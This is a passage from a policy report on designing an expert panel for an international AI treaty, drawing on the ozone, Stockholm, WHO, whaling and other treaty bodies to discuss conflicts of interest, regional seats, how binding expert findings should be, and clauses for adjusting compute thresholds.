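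The ban has gaps where AI experts' ties are most common, because it applies only from the time a candidate applies until the term ends. A researcher can leave a laboratory shortly before applying and join another one afterwards. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties are hard to avoid because companies employ so many of the people who have trained large models. Former staff may also be more willing than others to criticise their old employer. Readers can at least learn about the connection from the five-year declaration.

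Shares are another gap, because owning part of a company is neither a job nor, on an ordinary reading, the kind of contract the ban describes. The form has a question about holdings of more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes. A member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could answer "no" with €45,000 at stake, though they might still have to disclose the shares under a general question at the end of the form. Staff at AI start-ups often receive part of their pay in shares and may keep them after leaving. A treaty body could require its experts to sell such holdings, or to stay out of decisions about the company if they can't.

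The ban also applies to "the expert" and does not clearly cover an expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Such evaluators need access to companies' models, and some also take payment from the companies. A company that dislikes their findings can choose another tester next time. METR has said it does not accept payment from companies for its evaluations, but it still needs access to their models, which some companies have let it use for free.

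This matters because the panel now takes part in enforcement, as it did with the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not show that any member has acted improperly, and the panel would be weaker without people who have tested advanced models.

### The UN panel's undisclosed interests

The UN panel has no similar ban, and four of its members have their main jobs at large technology companies. While governments were negotiating the panel's terms in 2025, one draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Another (United Nations, 2025) required disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term, but omitted those three adjectives. The omission would have left candidates more room to decide that a tie was not a conflict.

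Disclosure to the UN helps the public only if the UN publishes it. The panel's July report names its donors, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it gives no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members. They want full declarations and a standing committee that can require members to withdraw. Of three existing practices they compare, they prefer the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of experts' forms, partly because the AI panel warns about the concentration of power in a few companies. The other two are WHO's disclosure of interests around its meetings and reports, and the climate panel's use of a committee that reviews forms in confidence. The critics disclose that one of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

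*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties are less direct than a salary, since a donor may have put money into an AI company and also fund a scientist's research institute without asking the scientist for anything. The EU's form would cover such a grant because it includes support from non-profit bodies as well as companies. If the UN had published similar forms in February, readers could have judged the ties before the panel's first report.

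Ties to states can also create conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee over a potential conflict of interest. A disclosure form that covers only ties to companies would not resolve that objection.

### Exclude, admit without a vote, or hear as witnesses

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued for excluding experts with conflicts of interest in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who says a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and has to be eliminated. The group argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also argued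 that if the panel is not objectively impartial, companies can challenge decisions that rely on it, as a drug company had done successfully in the EU's highest court that March. Experts with conflicts could instead sit on the Act's advisory forum, which openly represents interested groups.

*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, takes the opposite view. It argues that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to attack models to find weaknesses, but that this need not matter if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That is close to the ozone panel's approach. It works less well when a panel has to judge one named company, because the few members who understand that company's systems may be the ones with ties to it.

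Letting experts with conflicts of interest take part without a vote achieves little in a body that seldom votes. The ozone panel works by consensus, so a member who can speak and draft has most of the influence that matters. In the EU panel, this rule could protect the company whose model is under review. A qualified alert needs the support of 31 of the 60 members, however many take part. If 12 had to stand aside because they had worked with the developer, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 48, or almost two thirds. The more experts a company had hired or funded, the harder it would be to issue an alert about its models. The Commission could avoid this by basing the threshold only on members who are free to vote.

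A panel can use industry experts' knowledge without giving them a part in the drafting by hearing them as witnesses. The ozone panel can already do this. At the request of three members, the EU panel's chair can ask for a hearing with companies and other groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. But witnesses choose what to disclose. The Stockholm committee received an incorrect assurance from the airline industry about UV-328, though an engineer on the committee might not have known it was wrong.

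An AI treaty would probably do best to keep current employees of AI companies off the panel but hear them as witnesses, with a duty to answer questions and supply data. Evaluators and former employees could be members if they published their ties and stood aside from cases involving companies they had recently worked for, tested or held shares in. The panel would lose some expertise on each case. Part-time members will usually need another employer, so the panel would lose less if the treaty paid for full-time staff who could learn to test models without depending on the companies' goodwill.

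## Regional seats and technical expertise

Keeping AI companies' employees off a panel leaves fewer experts to choose from, and dividing the seats by region reduces the choice further. Governments have insisted on some geographical balance in every panel compared here, but much more strictly in some than in others. The Stockholm Convention fixes the number of seats for each region, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol only set a target for their technology panel.

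### How members get their seats

| Panel | Seats | Who nominates | Who appoints | Regional or nationality limits | Term | Expertise required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | 18–22 | individual governments | meeting of the parties | target of about half from developing countries | up to 4 years, renewable | skills on a published list of gaps |
| Stockholm committee | 31 | governments, through their regions | conference of the parties | Africa 8, Asia-Pacific 8, Western Europe and others 7, Latin America and Caribbean 5, Central and Eastern Europe 3 | 4 years, at most two terms in a row | chemical assessment or management |
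| WHO emergency committees | not fixed; 15 and 16 for mpox | each state can add one expert to a roster | Director-General | regard to geographical balance; should include a nominee of the affected country | set for each event | whatever the event calls for |
| EU AI panel | up to 60 | experts apply themselves | European Commission | one to three per participating country; at least four fifths from those countries | 2 years, renewable | AI, its impacts or enforcement |
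| UN AI panel | 40 | open call, including governments' candidates | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | balance of regions; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | 3 years | AI and related fields |

Under *SC-1/7*, the 2005 Stockholm Convention decision that set up the committee, the conference names the governments that will fill each region's seats, and each government designates one expert. The convention's *POPRC Members* still gives the same regional shares. These shares favour the West somewhat, since the decision listed 29 countries for the seven Western seats and 53 for Africa's eight.

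Members from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America together hold 21 of the 31 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority when every member attends. On chlorpyrifos, members from these regions disagreed about exemptions and did not act as a bloc.

Under the EU rule, the European Commission must appoint at least one national of each participating country (the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but only if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. The Commission's published list has members from 29 of the 30 countries, all but Liechtenstein, and seven countries have the maximum of three. In all, 49 members come from participating countries, one more than the minimum of 48 for a panel of 60. The rule goes by nationality, not workplace, so a Lithuanian who works at a laboratory in California counts as a Lithuanian.

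### What members from more regions bring

The best evidence that local knowledge matters is the ozone panel's own list of gaps, which it calls a matrix of needed expertise. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) lists a need for someone from Pakistan who knows about halons in merchant ships and how shipbreakers recover them. It also lists specialists in foam production from India and China, and people from small and medium-sized firms in southern Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. In these entries, where someone works is part of the expertise, because an engineer in Britain could know the chemistry of halons well without knowing what happens to them in a Pakistani shipyard.

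WHO's drug committee took the opposite approach with coca leaf when its secretariat excluded experts from the Andes. This kept out people with strong views, but probably also those who knew most about how farmers and traders use the leaf.

The second argument is that governments accept findings more readily when their own region helped to produce them. Pia Kohler's *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2021) examines expert committees that advise environmental treaties. Her 2006 article looks at how governments negotiated the membership of the Stockholm and Rotterdam committees. Their bargaining over seats suggests they thought more than the science mattered.

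Regional seats may be necessary for a conference to accept its committee's recommendations, but they are clearly not sufficient. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *CRC Members*, that treaty's committee has 31 government-designated members, as Stockholm's does, with the same regional shares and terms. Yet the Stockholm conference accepts its committee's recommendations and the Rotterdam conference often does not, so the difference must come from something other than representation.

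The third argument is that rich countries tend to dominate when seats are not reserved. The ozone panel's record supports this less strongly than one might expect. Of the 22 members named in TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025), ten came from developing countries, or 45%, close to the target of half. Four were American, three British and three Brazilian. The only African member was Egyptian, so none came from sub-Saharan Africa.

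The panel came that close to its target partly because of its senior experts, who are appointed to add skills that the co-chairs lack. The rules provide for two to four of them. In 2025 there were six, five of them from developing countries. Only five of the other 16 members, who lead the panel and its specialist committees, came from developing countries. The loose target therefore produced a respectable total, but richer countries still held most of the leading posts.

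### What regional seats cost

Critics of regional seats worry first that they weaken a panel's expertise. Under the Stockholm Convention's rules, governments should consider the balance of skills within their region and include expertise in health and the environment. But the five regions choose separately, so all of them could send toxicologists and none an economist. The conference can consider the overall balance when it appoints members, but by then the regions have already agreed on the names.

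It is hard to show that this has damaged the committee's work. Its best-known lapse, over UV-328, happened because members did not know what was in aircraft parts, and a committee chosen purely on scientific merit would probably not have known either.

The second drawback is that members may speak for their governments. Unlike the ozone panel's rules, the Stockholm committee's 2005 terms of reference neither exclude current government representatives nor forbid members to take instructions. During the chlorpyrifos debate, the member from Sierra Leone said, as a diplomat would, that he represented 52 countries. His information about what maize farmers needed may still have been correct, and other members could examine it. It would be a larger problem if a member presented a government's position as a personal scientific judgement, because colleagues would have no way to tell.

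Regional seats can also stay empty for reasons unrelated to science. At the joint chemicals conferences in May 2025, Central and Eastern European governments could not agree on their nominations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Two of them blocked the region's nominees, and the others then held a vote that Russia said the group had never agreed to hold. Too few delegates were in the hall for the conferences to settle the matter. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences each elected 15 experts for terms starting in 2026, none of them from that region.

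Two of the region's three seats on the Stockholm committee were due to rotate in May 2026. The region may have filled them later, because it can choose its own procedure for vacancies between conferences. A similar dispute, over the Eastern European nominee to the ozone treaty's compliance committee, held up that treaty's whole meeting in November 2025, IISD reports. The ozone treaty's technology panel has no regional seats to dispute, but the same meeting postponed a decision on the panel's organisation.

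Participation is harder to judge than membership. Thirty of the 31 Stockholm members attended the 2025 meeting, but a member can attend without contributing much. The committee's meetings have interpretation into the six UN languages, but the secretariat translates only the main documents, such as the risk profile and the meeting's recommendations. The ozone panel and its committees meet and write only in English. The training and translated handbook that the Rotterdam parties agreed on in 2025 should help. The Stockholm Convention's *Supporting Effective Participation in the Work of the POPRC* also describes a programme that teaches governments and observers how reviews work. Even with such training, members still have to do the months of reading that a review requires.

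### Ways to have both

The ozone panel publishes a matrix of the expertise it needs and must update it at least once a year, but governments may ignore it. Under earlier terms of reference, published by UNEP, the panel saw nominations first and recommended candidates to the parties. Nominations now go straight to the meeting of the parties, so the panel cannot screen candidates.

In 2018 the parties asked for a review of the panel's balance and of the skills it would need for the Kigali Amendment (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/15*). A year later they asked governments to use a standard nomination form, and asked the panel to report annually on how nominations were handled (UNEP). In a decision appointing several members, they also urged governments to consult the co-chairs and the matrix before nominating anyone (UNEP). These repeated requests suggest that governments do not always do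 so. Still, the 2026 matrix lists no gaps for the refrigeration committee, which matters most for HFCs.

Each ozone committee is supposed to have two co-chairs, chosen for balance in geography, gender and expertise. In 2025 four of the five committees had co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The exception was the fire suppression committee, whose three co-chairs came from Britain, Russia and the United States. It is also the committee now looking for people from Pakistan, Latin America, the Middle East and southern Africa. Co-chairs appoint the other members, so a committee led only from richer countries may know fewer candidates elsewhere.

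The Stockholm committee can invite up to 30 outside experts, almost as many as it has members, from a roster that governments fill. If nobody on the roster knows the subject, it can invite experts from elsewhere. Invited experts cannot vote, so the regions keep control of the decision while the committee gains knowledge its members lack.

**Separate drafting groups.** Small groups write the Stockholm committee's risk profiles between meetings. A member must chair each group, but invited experts and observers can join, so the people who know a chemical best can work on the text even if their region has no free seat. The full committee then decides. But those who write the first draft have a good deal of influence over the final one, and members with little time or staff are the least likely to volunteer.

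The Stockholm Convention covers travel and living costs for members and invited experts from developing countries and countries in economic transition. The ozone treaty's trust fund also covers some experts' costs, including those of a consultant on the task force that estimated the Multilateral Fund's needs. Neither arrangement pays for the work itself. A self-employed engineer in Lusaka probably can't give a panel weeks of unpaid work, as a professor on a secure salary can. The EU pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests, which may do more for participation than covering travel.

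### Who would sit on an AI panel

The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counted in 2025, and a few companies trained most of the strongest ones. The two countries' share of seats on an expert panel would vary widely with the method of allocation. On Stockholm's model, with one expert per government, they would hold at most two of 31 seats. The UN panel's cap allows them four of 40. The ozone panel has no cap, and in 2025 it had four American and two Chinese members out of 22 (27%). The EU panel has two American members and one Chinese member out of 60, although some of its European members have worked for American companies.

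How much regional seats matter depends on the panel's task. A training run's compute is the same wherever it is calculated, so the case for local evidence is weak when a panel only has to estimate compute or test a model's abilities. The case is much stronger when a panel assesses harm, because researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka are more likely to notice that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili or Bengali, or that fraudsters are using it in a way nobody in San Francisco had thought of. A panel could sensibly choose the people who measure models almost entirely for their skill, and use regional seats for the committee that judges which risks deserve a rule. Governments without AI companies would then have a say in the judgement that affects them most. They would have to trust measurements made largely by other people, though they could reasonably ask to send observers.

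The panel would lose different things depending on which of the two big countries stayed away. Without the United States, it would lose a legal route to the companies with the most leading models, including models they use only internally. It might also lose money. The climate panel's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because American funding stopped, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. About 50 Americans still serve as authors and reviewers for that panel, so some scientists can keep contributing knowledge after their government leaves, but they can't order a company to hand over its data.

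Without China, the panel would know less about how developers get strong results from little computation. DeepSeek-V3 matched a model trained with more than ten times as much computation, and a panel that misunderstood how it did so could easily set a compute limit too high. Some of that knowledge is public, because DeepSeek publishes its models and describes how it trained them. The political loss would probably be greater than the technical one. American officials would be unlikely to accept limits on their own companies from a panel with no insight into Chinese laboratories, and Chinese officials could object in the same way to a panel with no insight into American ones.

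A treaty's membership rule could worsen the loss of expertise when a country stays out. Stockholm's panel members must come from countries that have joined the treaty, and the United States has not, so no American can hold a seat. If an AI treaty copied this rule and the United States stayed out, American engineers could take part only as invited experts without a vote. The EU's rule leaves up to a fifth of the seats open to nationals of other countries, which allowed two Americans and a Chinese researcher to join its panel.

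## Advisory, default and automatic triggers compared

A panel's influence depends partly on what has to happen after it reports. The record offers only weak evidence that governments follow experts more closely when the law gives the experts' findings more weight. The first table lists the rules, roughly from the weakest trigger to the strongest, and the second gives the results. The tables leave out the UN's AI panel because no rule depends on its findings.

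| Case | Legal weight of the finding | Who decides | If nobody acts | How a state escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI compute threshold | advisory, with no set role | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | threshold stays | no way out |
| Ozone limits | advisory | two thirds of those voting, with a majority in each group of countries | old limit stays | no way out |
| WHO emergencies | advisory | Director-General alone | no emergency | may ignore the recommendations |
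| Commercial whaling | changes must rest on scientific findings | three quarters of votes cast | limit stays at zero | objection within 90 days |
| Drugs, 1961 treaty | Commission accepts or rejects it | majority of members voting | old schedule stays | no way out |
| Drugs, 1971 treaty | decisive on medical facts only | 36 of 53 members | old schedule stays | partial opt-out |
| Stockholm | duty to decide | three quarters of votes cast | chemical stays unlisted | exemption or opt-out |
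| Rotterdam | duty to decide | consensus | chemical stays unlisted | no way out |
| Anti-doping | default rule | two thirds of all parties can block | change takes effect | opt-out |
| Southern bluefin tuna | close to automatic | all members, to depart from the formula | members break their own rule | no way out |

| Case | How often governments followed the advice | Time from first proposal to binding rule |
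|---|---|---|
| EU AI compute threshold | no published advice so far | no change yet |
| Ozone limits | no count possible, since the panels propose no limits | about 14 months (HCFCs, 2007–08) |
| WHO emergencies | all but once, in 2022 | up to two days after the advice |
| Commercial whaling | never used the recommended method | none since the early 1990s |
| Drugs | 1 of 8 on cannabis; 3 of 3 in March 2026 | nearly two years from the cannabis advice to the vote |
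| Stockholm | 25 of 25, some with extra exemptions | more than five years (chlorpyrifos) |
| Rotterdam | 5 of 13 in 2022–2025 | at least ten years (fenthion) |
| Anti-doping | apparently every year | about three months |
| Southern bluefin tuna | every run since 2011, with the first increase phased in | nine years to agree on a formula, then under two years per limit |

The whaling convention has the strictest wording about science and the worst record of following it, while WHO's Director-General only has to consider his committee's advice and nearly always follows it. How large a majority governments need and what happens if they do nothing seem to matter more than the wording.

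### Where the time goes

The anti-doping rule is fast because it requires no meeting. The WHO procedure is even faster, but there a single official activates rules that states have already accepted.

Under the Stockholm Convention, much of the delay comes after governments have agreed. The conference listed UV-328 in May 2023, but the UN did not send the official notice that starts the one-year opt-out period until 26 February 2024, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Of the roughly 49 months between the committee's screening decision and the binding rule, 21 came after the listing. The notice took more than nine months, compared with five for PFHxS in 2022. A treaty could save some of that time by setting a deadline for the notice.

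At the same joint meetings in May 2023, the Rotterdam parties listed terbufos, an insecticide, and the listing bound all of them from 22 October, according to the decision reprinted by the UK government (2024). It took five months to take effect, compared with 21 for UV-328. Rotterdam is the quicker treaty when its parties agree, which is rare, because it doesn't give them a year to opt out.

In the first table, a state can usually either opt out of a change or veto it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, changes to the annex that lists chemicals require consensus, and a party has a year to refuse a change to any other annex. The ozone adjustments and the 1961 drug treaty are exceptions, but the ozone parties have never put an adjustment to a vote, and Bolivia got around the drug treaty's lack of an opt-out by leaving and rejoining with a reservation.

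Exits reduce coverage. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names 20 states, including China, India, Russia and Canada, that are bound by a new listing only once they ratify it. In May 2022 Canada accepted one of the three changes that the conference had adopted in 2019, according to the UN Treaty Collection (2022). By then, all three had bound most other parties for about a year and a half. Stockholm's record of 25 out of 25 counts decisions, which may not bind some of the largest chemical producers.

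### Similar committees and similar formulas

The Stockholm and Rotterdam committees are set up alike and both recommended listing chlorpyrifos, so the quality of the experts can't explain why one conference acts and the other does not. In several cases the Rotterdam parties do not dispute the committee's finding, according to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023) on the proposed new annex. In 2025, six parties blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos. Under the anti-doping rule, blocking it would have taken 112 of the 167 parties.

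The whale and tuna formulas suggest that the voting rule alone does not determine whether a formula is used. Tuna members need unanimity, which is harder to reach than the three-quarters majority required for whales, yet they adopted their formula and use it.

The two commissions differ in what happens without a deal. The whale limit stays at zero, which suits most of the members. The tuna members all wanted to keep fishing a depleted stock, so deadlock threatened them all. The small number of tuna members or the promise of a first increase might also explain the outcome, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

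### What so few cases can show

These cases are poor evidence for a causal claim. People write about them because something went well or badly, so treaties whose technical committees do routine work without controversy are missing. Governments also choose how strong to make a trigger, and they probably choose strong ones where they already expect to agree. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) makes the related point that states may comply with a treaty mainly because it asks little that they would not have done anyway. If so, the tuna formula may reflect agreement more than cause it.

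Comparing the same governments before and after a rule change is somewhat better. The whaling commission had fought over subsistence quotas before it adopted the renewal rule, and the first renewal afterwards passed by consensus. This is what we would expect if the stronger trigger worked, but it is only one renewal, and the committee's advice was favourable. At most, the cases support the view that a strong trigger helps governments keep acting on an aim they already share, and none of them shows a strong trigger creating that aim.

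### Does binding force draw politics into the panel?

The main argument against strong triggers is that the more binding a panel's findings are, the more the panel loses the independence that made its experts worth following. A government that can vote down a recommendation can leave the panel alone. If the finding is binding, the government has to influence who sits on the panel or what the panel writes.

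Expert bodies can face disputes and lobbying when their findings affect treaty rules. Whaling scientists argued over how to classify stocks when a stock's class determined its quota. The parties to the ozone treaty ordered a review of the methyl bromide committee after a dispute with a large user over the tonnages it recommended. Governments that want international controls on ketamine lobby WHO.

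The dispute over brominated dioxins in 2025 is perhaps the clearest example. According to *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a press release from the BRS Conventions' joint secretariat, the experts agreed that the chemicals met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants but not that they warranted global controls, which is the conclusion that moves a review forward. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, however, reports that members also disagreed about long-range transport and harm to health. The Chinese and Indian members wanted evidence that the transport itself caused harm, and one member could recall only one listed chemical for which such evidence existed.

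The 2027 conference will be the first since 2009 with no new chemicals to consider, because the committee sent none on. The members who objected would have had little chance of blocking a chemical through their governments at the conference, where three quarters of the votes are enough to add one.

However, China and India are two of the 20 states that are bound by a listing only if they ratify it. If the objections were political, they were probably about lost export markets or future rules on plastics, and a weaker trigger would not have removed either concern.

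Panels with little power attract political fights too. The United States forced a vote on the members of the UN's AI panel, which is not allowed to recommend rules. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the two governments that blocked Eastern Europe's nominees in 2025 did so under three treaties at once, including the Basel Convention on shipments of hazardous waste. They blocked candidates for posts that help run the conferences as well as for expert seats, so the dispute can't have been mainly about the legal force of scientific advice.

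The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, allows a before-and-after comparison because its standards were voluntary until 1995, when a new World Trade Organization agreement made them a benchmark in trade disputes. Its members rejected residue limits for growth hormones in beef in 1991, then adopted them in July 1995 by 33 votes to 29, although they normally sought consensus. The European Community banned hormone-treated beef and now risked having to defend the ban in a trade case, so legal force raised the stakes of an existing dispute. The voters were government delegates, not the scientists who had judged the residues safe.

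Political scientists draw different lessons about how close expert bodies should be to governments. Peter Haas argues in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) that science influences policy most when experts reach agreement at a distance from governments. In *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes* (2000), Steinar Andresen, Tora Skodvin and colleagues compared five regimes, including those for ozone, climate and whaling. They concluded that expert bodies need both integrity, meaning enough distance from decision-makers for people to believe them, and involvement, meaning enough contact for their advice to be used. They also thought that good design had limited effect where governments' interests conflicted sharply.

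The 1993 whaling case seems to favour Andresen and colleagues, because governments rejected the scientists' advice even though it was unanimous. Haas could answer that governments had nominated many of those scientists, so they never had the distance from governments that he recommends. The Stockholm committee is harder for him to explain, because it is full of officials and governments have listed everything it has recommended.

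Defenders of strong triggers reply that politics also affects the outcome under weak ones, but later, when governments decide. Governments added the extra exemptions for chlorpyrifos at that stage. Timo Seppälä, the committee's Finnish member, said that several countries had reviewed their uses of the three chemicals listed in 2025 only after the committee had made its recommendations. A government that knows it can reopen the matter at the conference has less reason to give the experts its evidence on time, so a weak trigger can leave a panel poorly informed as well as allow governments to ignore its advice.

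No trigger keeps politics out, but an exemption added at a conference leaves a public record, whereas pressure on someone drafting a report may leave none. That is a good reason to keep a final vote on questions that depend mainly on values, such as how much risk to accept, but a weaker one when experts are only measuring something.

### Designs between advice and a formula

Treaty drafters can combine several devices that are stronger than advice but leave governments some control.

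A duty to decide by a set date keeps expert advice from waiting indefinitely. The EU's AI Office has such a deadline for alerts from the scientific panel, whereas the Rotterdam conference can keep postponing its decision on a chemical to the next meeting. Missing the deadline also needs a consequence, and a treaty could make the expert advice apply provisionally if the deadline passed without a decision. The 1961 drug treaty already allows provisional controls, which the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order before it makes a final decision on a drug.

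A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with governments but makes it harder for them to ignore the experts quietly. With such a duty, we might know why the Commission on Narcotic Drugs rejected most of the cannabis advice. Governments can give insincere reasons, as opponents of whaling probably did in 1993, but others can test reasons that are written down. When the International Court of Justice ruled on Japan's research whaling, it relied partly on Japan's failure to explain its sample sizes.

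Capping the size of each change makes a formula easier to adopt, since no single result can ruin anyone. But a cap slows cuts as well as increases. If the tuna stock collapsed after 2027, the formula could lower the catch limit of 23,647 tonnes by only about an eighth the next time it was run, and for a deeper cut members would have to rely on the scientific committee to declare exceptional circumstances.

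Reversal by vote lets expert advice take effect unless enough governments object, and the number required determines how much power the experts gain. If blocking the cannabis proposals of 2020 had required objections from two thirds of the Commission's 53 members, or 36, two proposals that failed would have passed. These were the proposals on dronabinol, with 28 votes against, and on extracts and tinctures, with 27. The cannabidiol footnote, with 43 against, would still have failed. If 27 objections had been enough, all four recorded votes would have ended as they did. This is only a rough guide, because governments might have voted differently under another rule.

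Under the two-thirds rule, the change on dronabinol would have taken effect even though more members opposed it than supported it. Governments accept that risk for doping, where they largely share an aim and can opt out. Most members of the whaling commission would surely refuse it. In 2018, 41 of the 68 governments voting rejected Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling, fewer than the two thirds needed to block it under this rule.

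## How an AI treaty could tie threshold changes to an expert body

By early December 2026, governments were discussing international AI rules in several places. None of these talks appears to have produced a compute limit or a procedure for changing one. The drafts that contain limits come from researchers.

### What the current talks would ask of experts

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados, António Guterres called for a risk framework within a year. It would include independent evaluation of the most advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* adds that he wants compatible national approaches rather than a uniform one, which leaves little room for a single binding threshold. The summit's closing call asked governments only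 to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

In September, Guterres mentioned an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which comes closer to a trigger. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada, Germany, South Africa and 17 other countries suggested exploring it. An expert finding could then require states to meet, though not to decide anything.

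Canada has also proposed a Technology Stability Board, which would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need urgent but did not say whether the board would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Financial Stability Board publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. Even without a treaty, a similar list of AI models would let experts influence which companies face extra rules, provided national regulators chose to follow it.

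The European Commission is seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk (2026), citing the Financial Times in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make agreement easier. The Commission has not said publicly what experts would do under the pact. Three civil society groups have asked EU leaders to back Canada's board.

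The United States and China are talking directly, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have proposed a joint expert body.

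### Who may move the limits in the written drafts

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The draft sets three thresholds.

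| Kind of training | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| any training run | 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| any training run | 10^22 FLOP | needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

A technical body would run the system, and its Director-General would propose threshold changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the change, so the old threshold would return after 30 days if they disagreed. Under the anti-doping convention, by contrast, the experts' change stands unless enough governments vote against it.

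The other parties would have no vote on a number that binds them. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to consent, and that it could not work without the two countries that lead in AI. Both points are fair, but other governments might wonder why they should sign. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could issue a slightly different change on day 31. This could turn a temporary power into a lasting one, although the council could dismiss a Director-General who tried it.

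An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the threshold entirely to governments. It proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. A yearly meeting ensures that governments consider whether to change the threshold, but they could still leave it where it is.

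### What experts may change, and on what evidence

Drafters could let experts move the number itself, the method of measuring compute, or a list of dangerous capabilities.

A committee could make some runs legal or illegal by changing how operations are counted, without changing the threshold. The MIRI draft counts either the operations a developer performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 8 × 10^23 operations at 32-bit precision would count as 1.6 × 10^24 and be illegal, while the same number at 8-bit precision would stay below the strict threshold. A treaty could let experts update the method on their own as long as the counts for a set of reference runs barely change, and refer larger changes to the parties.

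A list of capabilities would track danger more closely than a compute threshold would. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit, but point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A list could therefore govern a model's release and monitoring, but not the decision to start training.

The evidence experts need also differs. To check the size of a training run, they need records of which chips ran and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that compute providers could potentially verify this without access to a company's proprietary information. Estimating efficiency gains requires much more information, because experts need to know how companies train their models. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the EU, DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training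 methods. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company staff.

The MIRI draft would give experts far more access. A report on any run above 10^22 FLOP would have to include all the training code and data, which the technical body's staff could inspect under supervision. Companies would surely resist this, but a panel with much less access would have to estimate efficiency from the outside.

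### Timing and direction

Large training runs can last months, so a treaty has to specify what happens to a run already under way when the limit changes. Stopping the run wastes money, but exempting it encourages companies to start runs just before each change. One compromise would be to exempt only runs that companies reported before the panel published its estimate.

There is a good case for making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Governments can later relax a limit that is too strict, but a limit that is too loose may let somebody train a model that nobody can recall. The MIRI draft tends to make tightening easier, since a security risk is seldom a reason to allow larger training runs.

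The objection to a limit that can only go down is that it would keep every overestimate of risk the panel made. Governments that expect this will hesitate to join, and the whaling moratorium shows how hard it can be to undo a restrictive default. A treaty could let the panel correct its own past errors in either direction but require a vote to loosen the limit for any other reason.

### A clause worked through with numbers

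Suppose a treaty requires international approval for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and adds a clause with three steps:

1. Each year the expert panel estimates the efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance has fallen.
2. It divides the limit by that factor, or by three if the factor is larger.
3. The new limit takes effect after 60 days unless two thirds of the parties object.

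The clause is meant to hold constant the ability of the strongest model that a developer can train without approval. The three cases use Ho and colleagues' range for how long the compute needed for a given ability takes to halve. Their central figure of eight months means compute efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, over a year.

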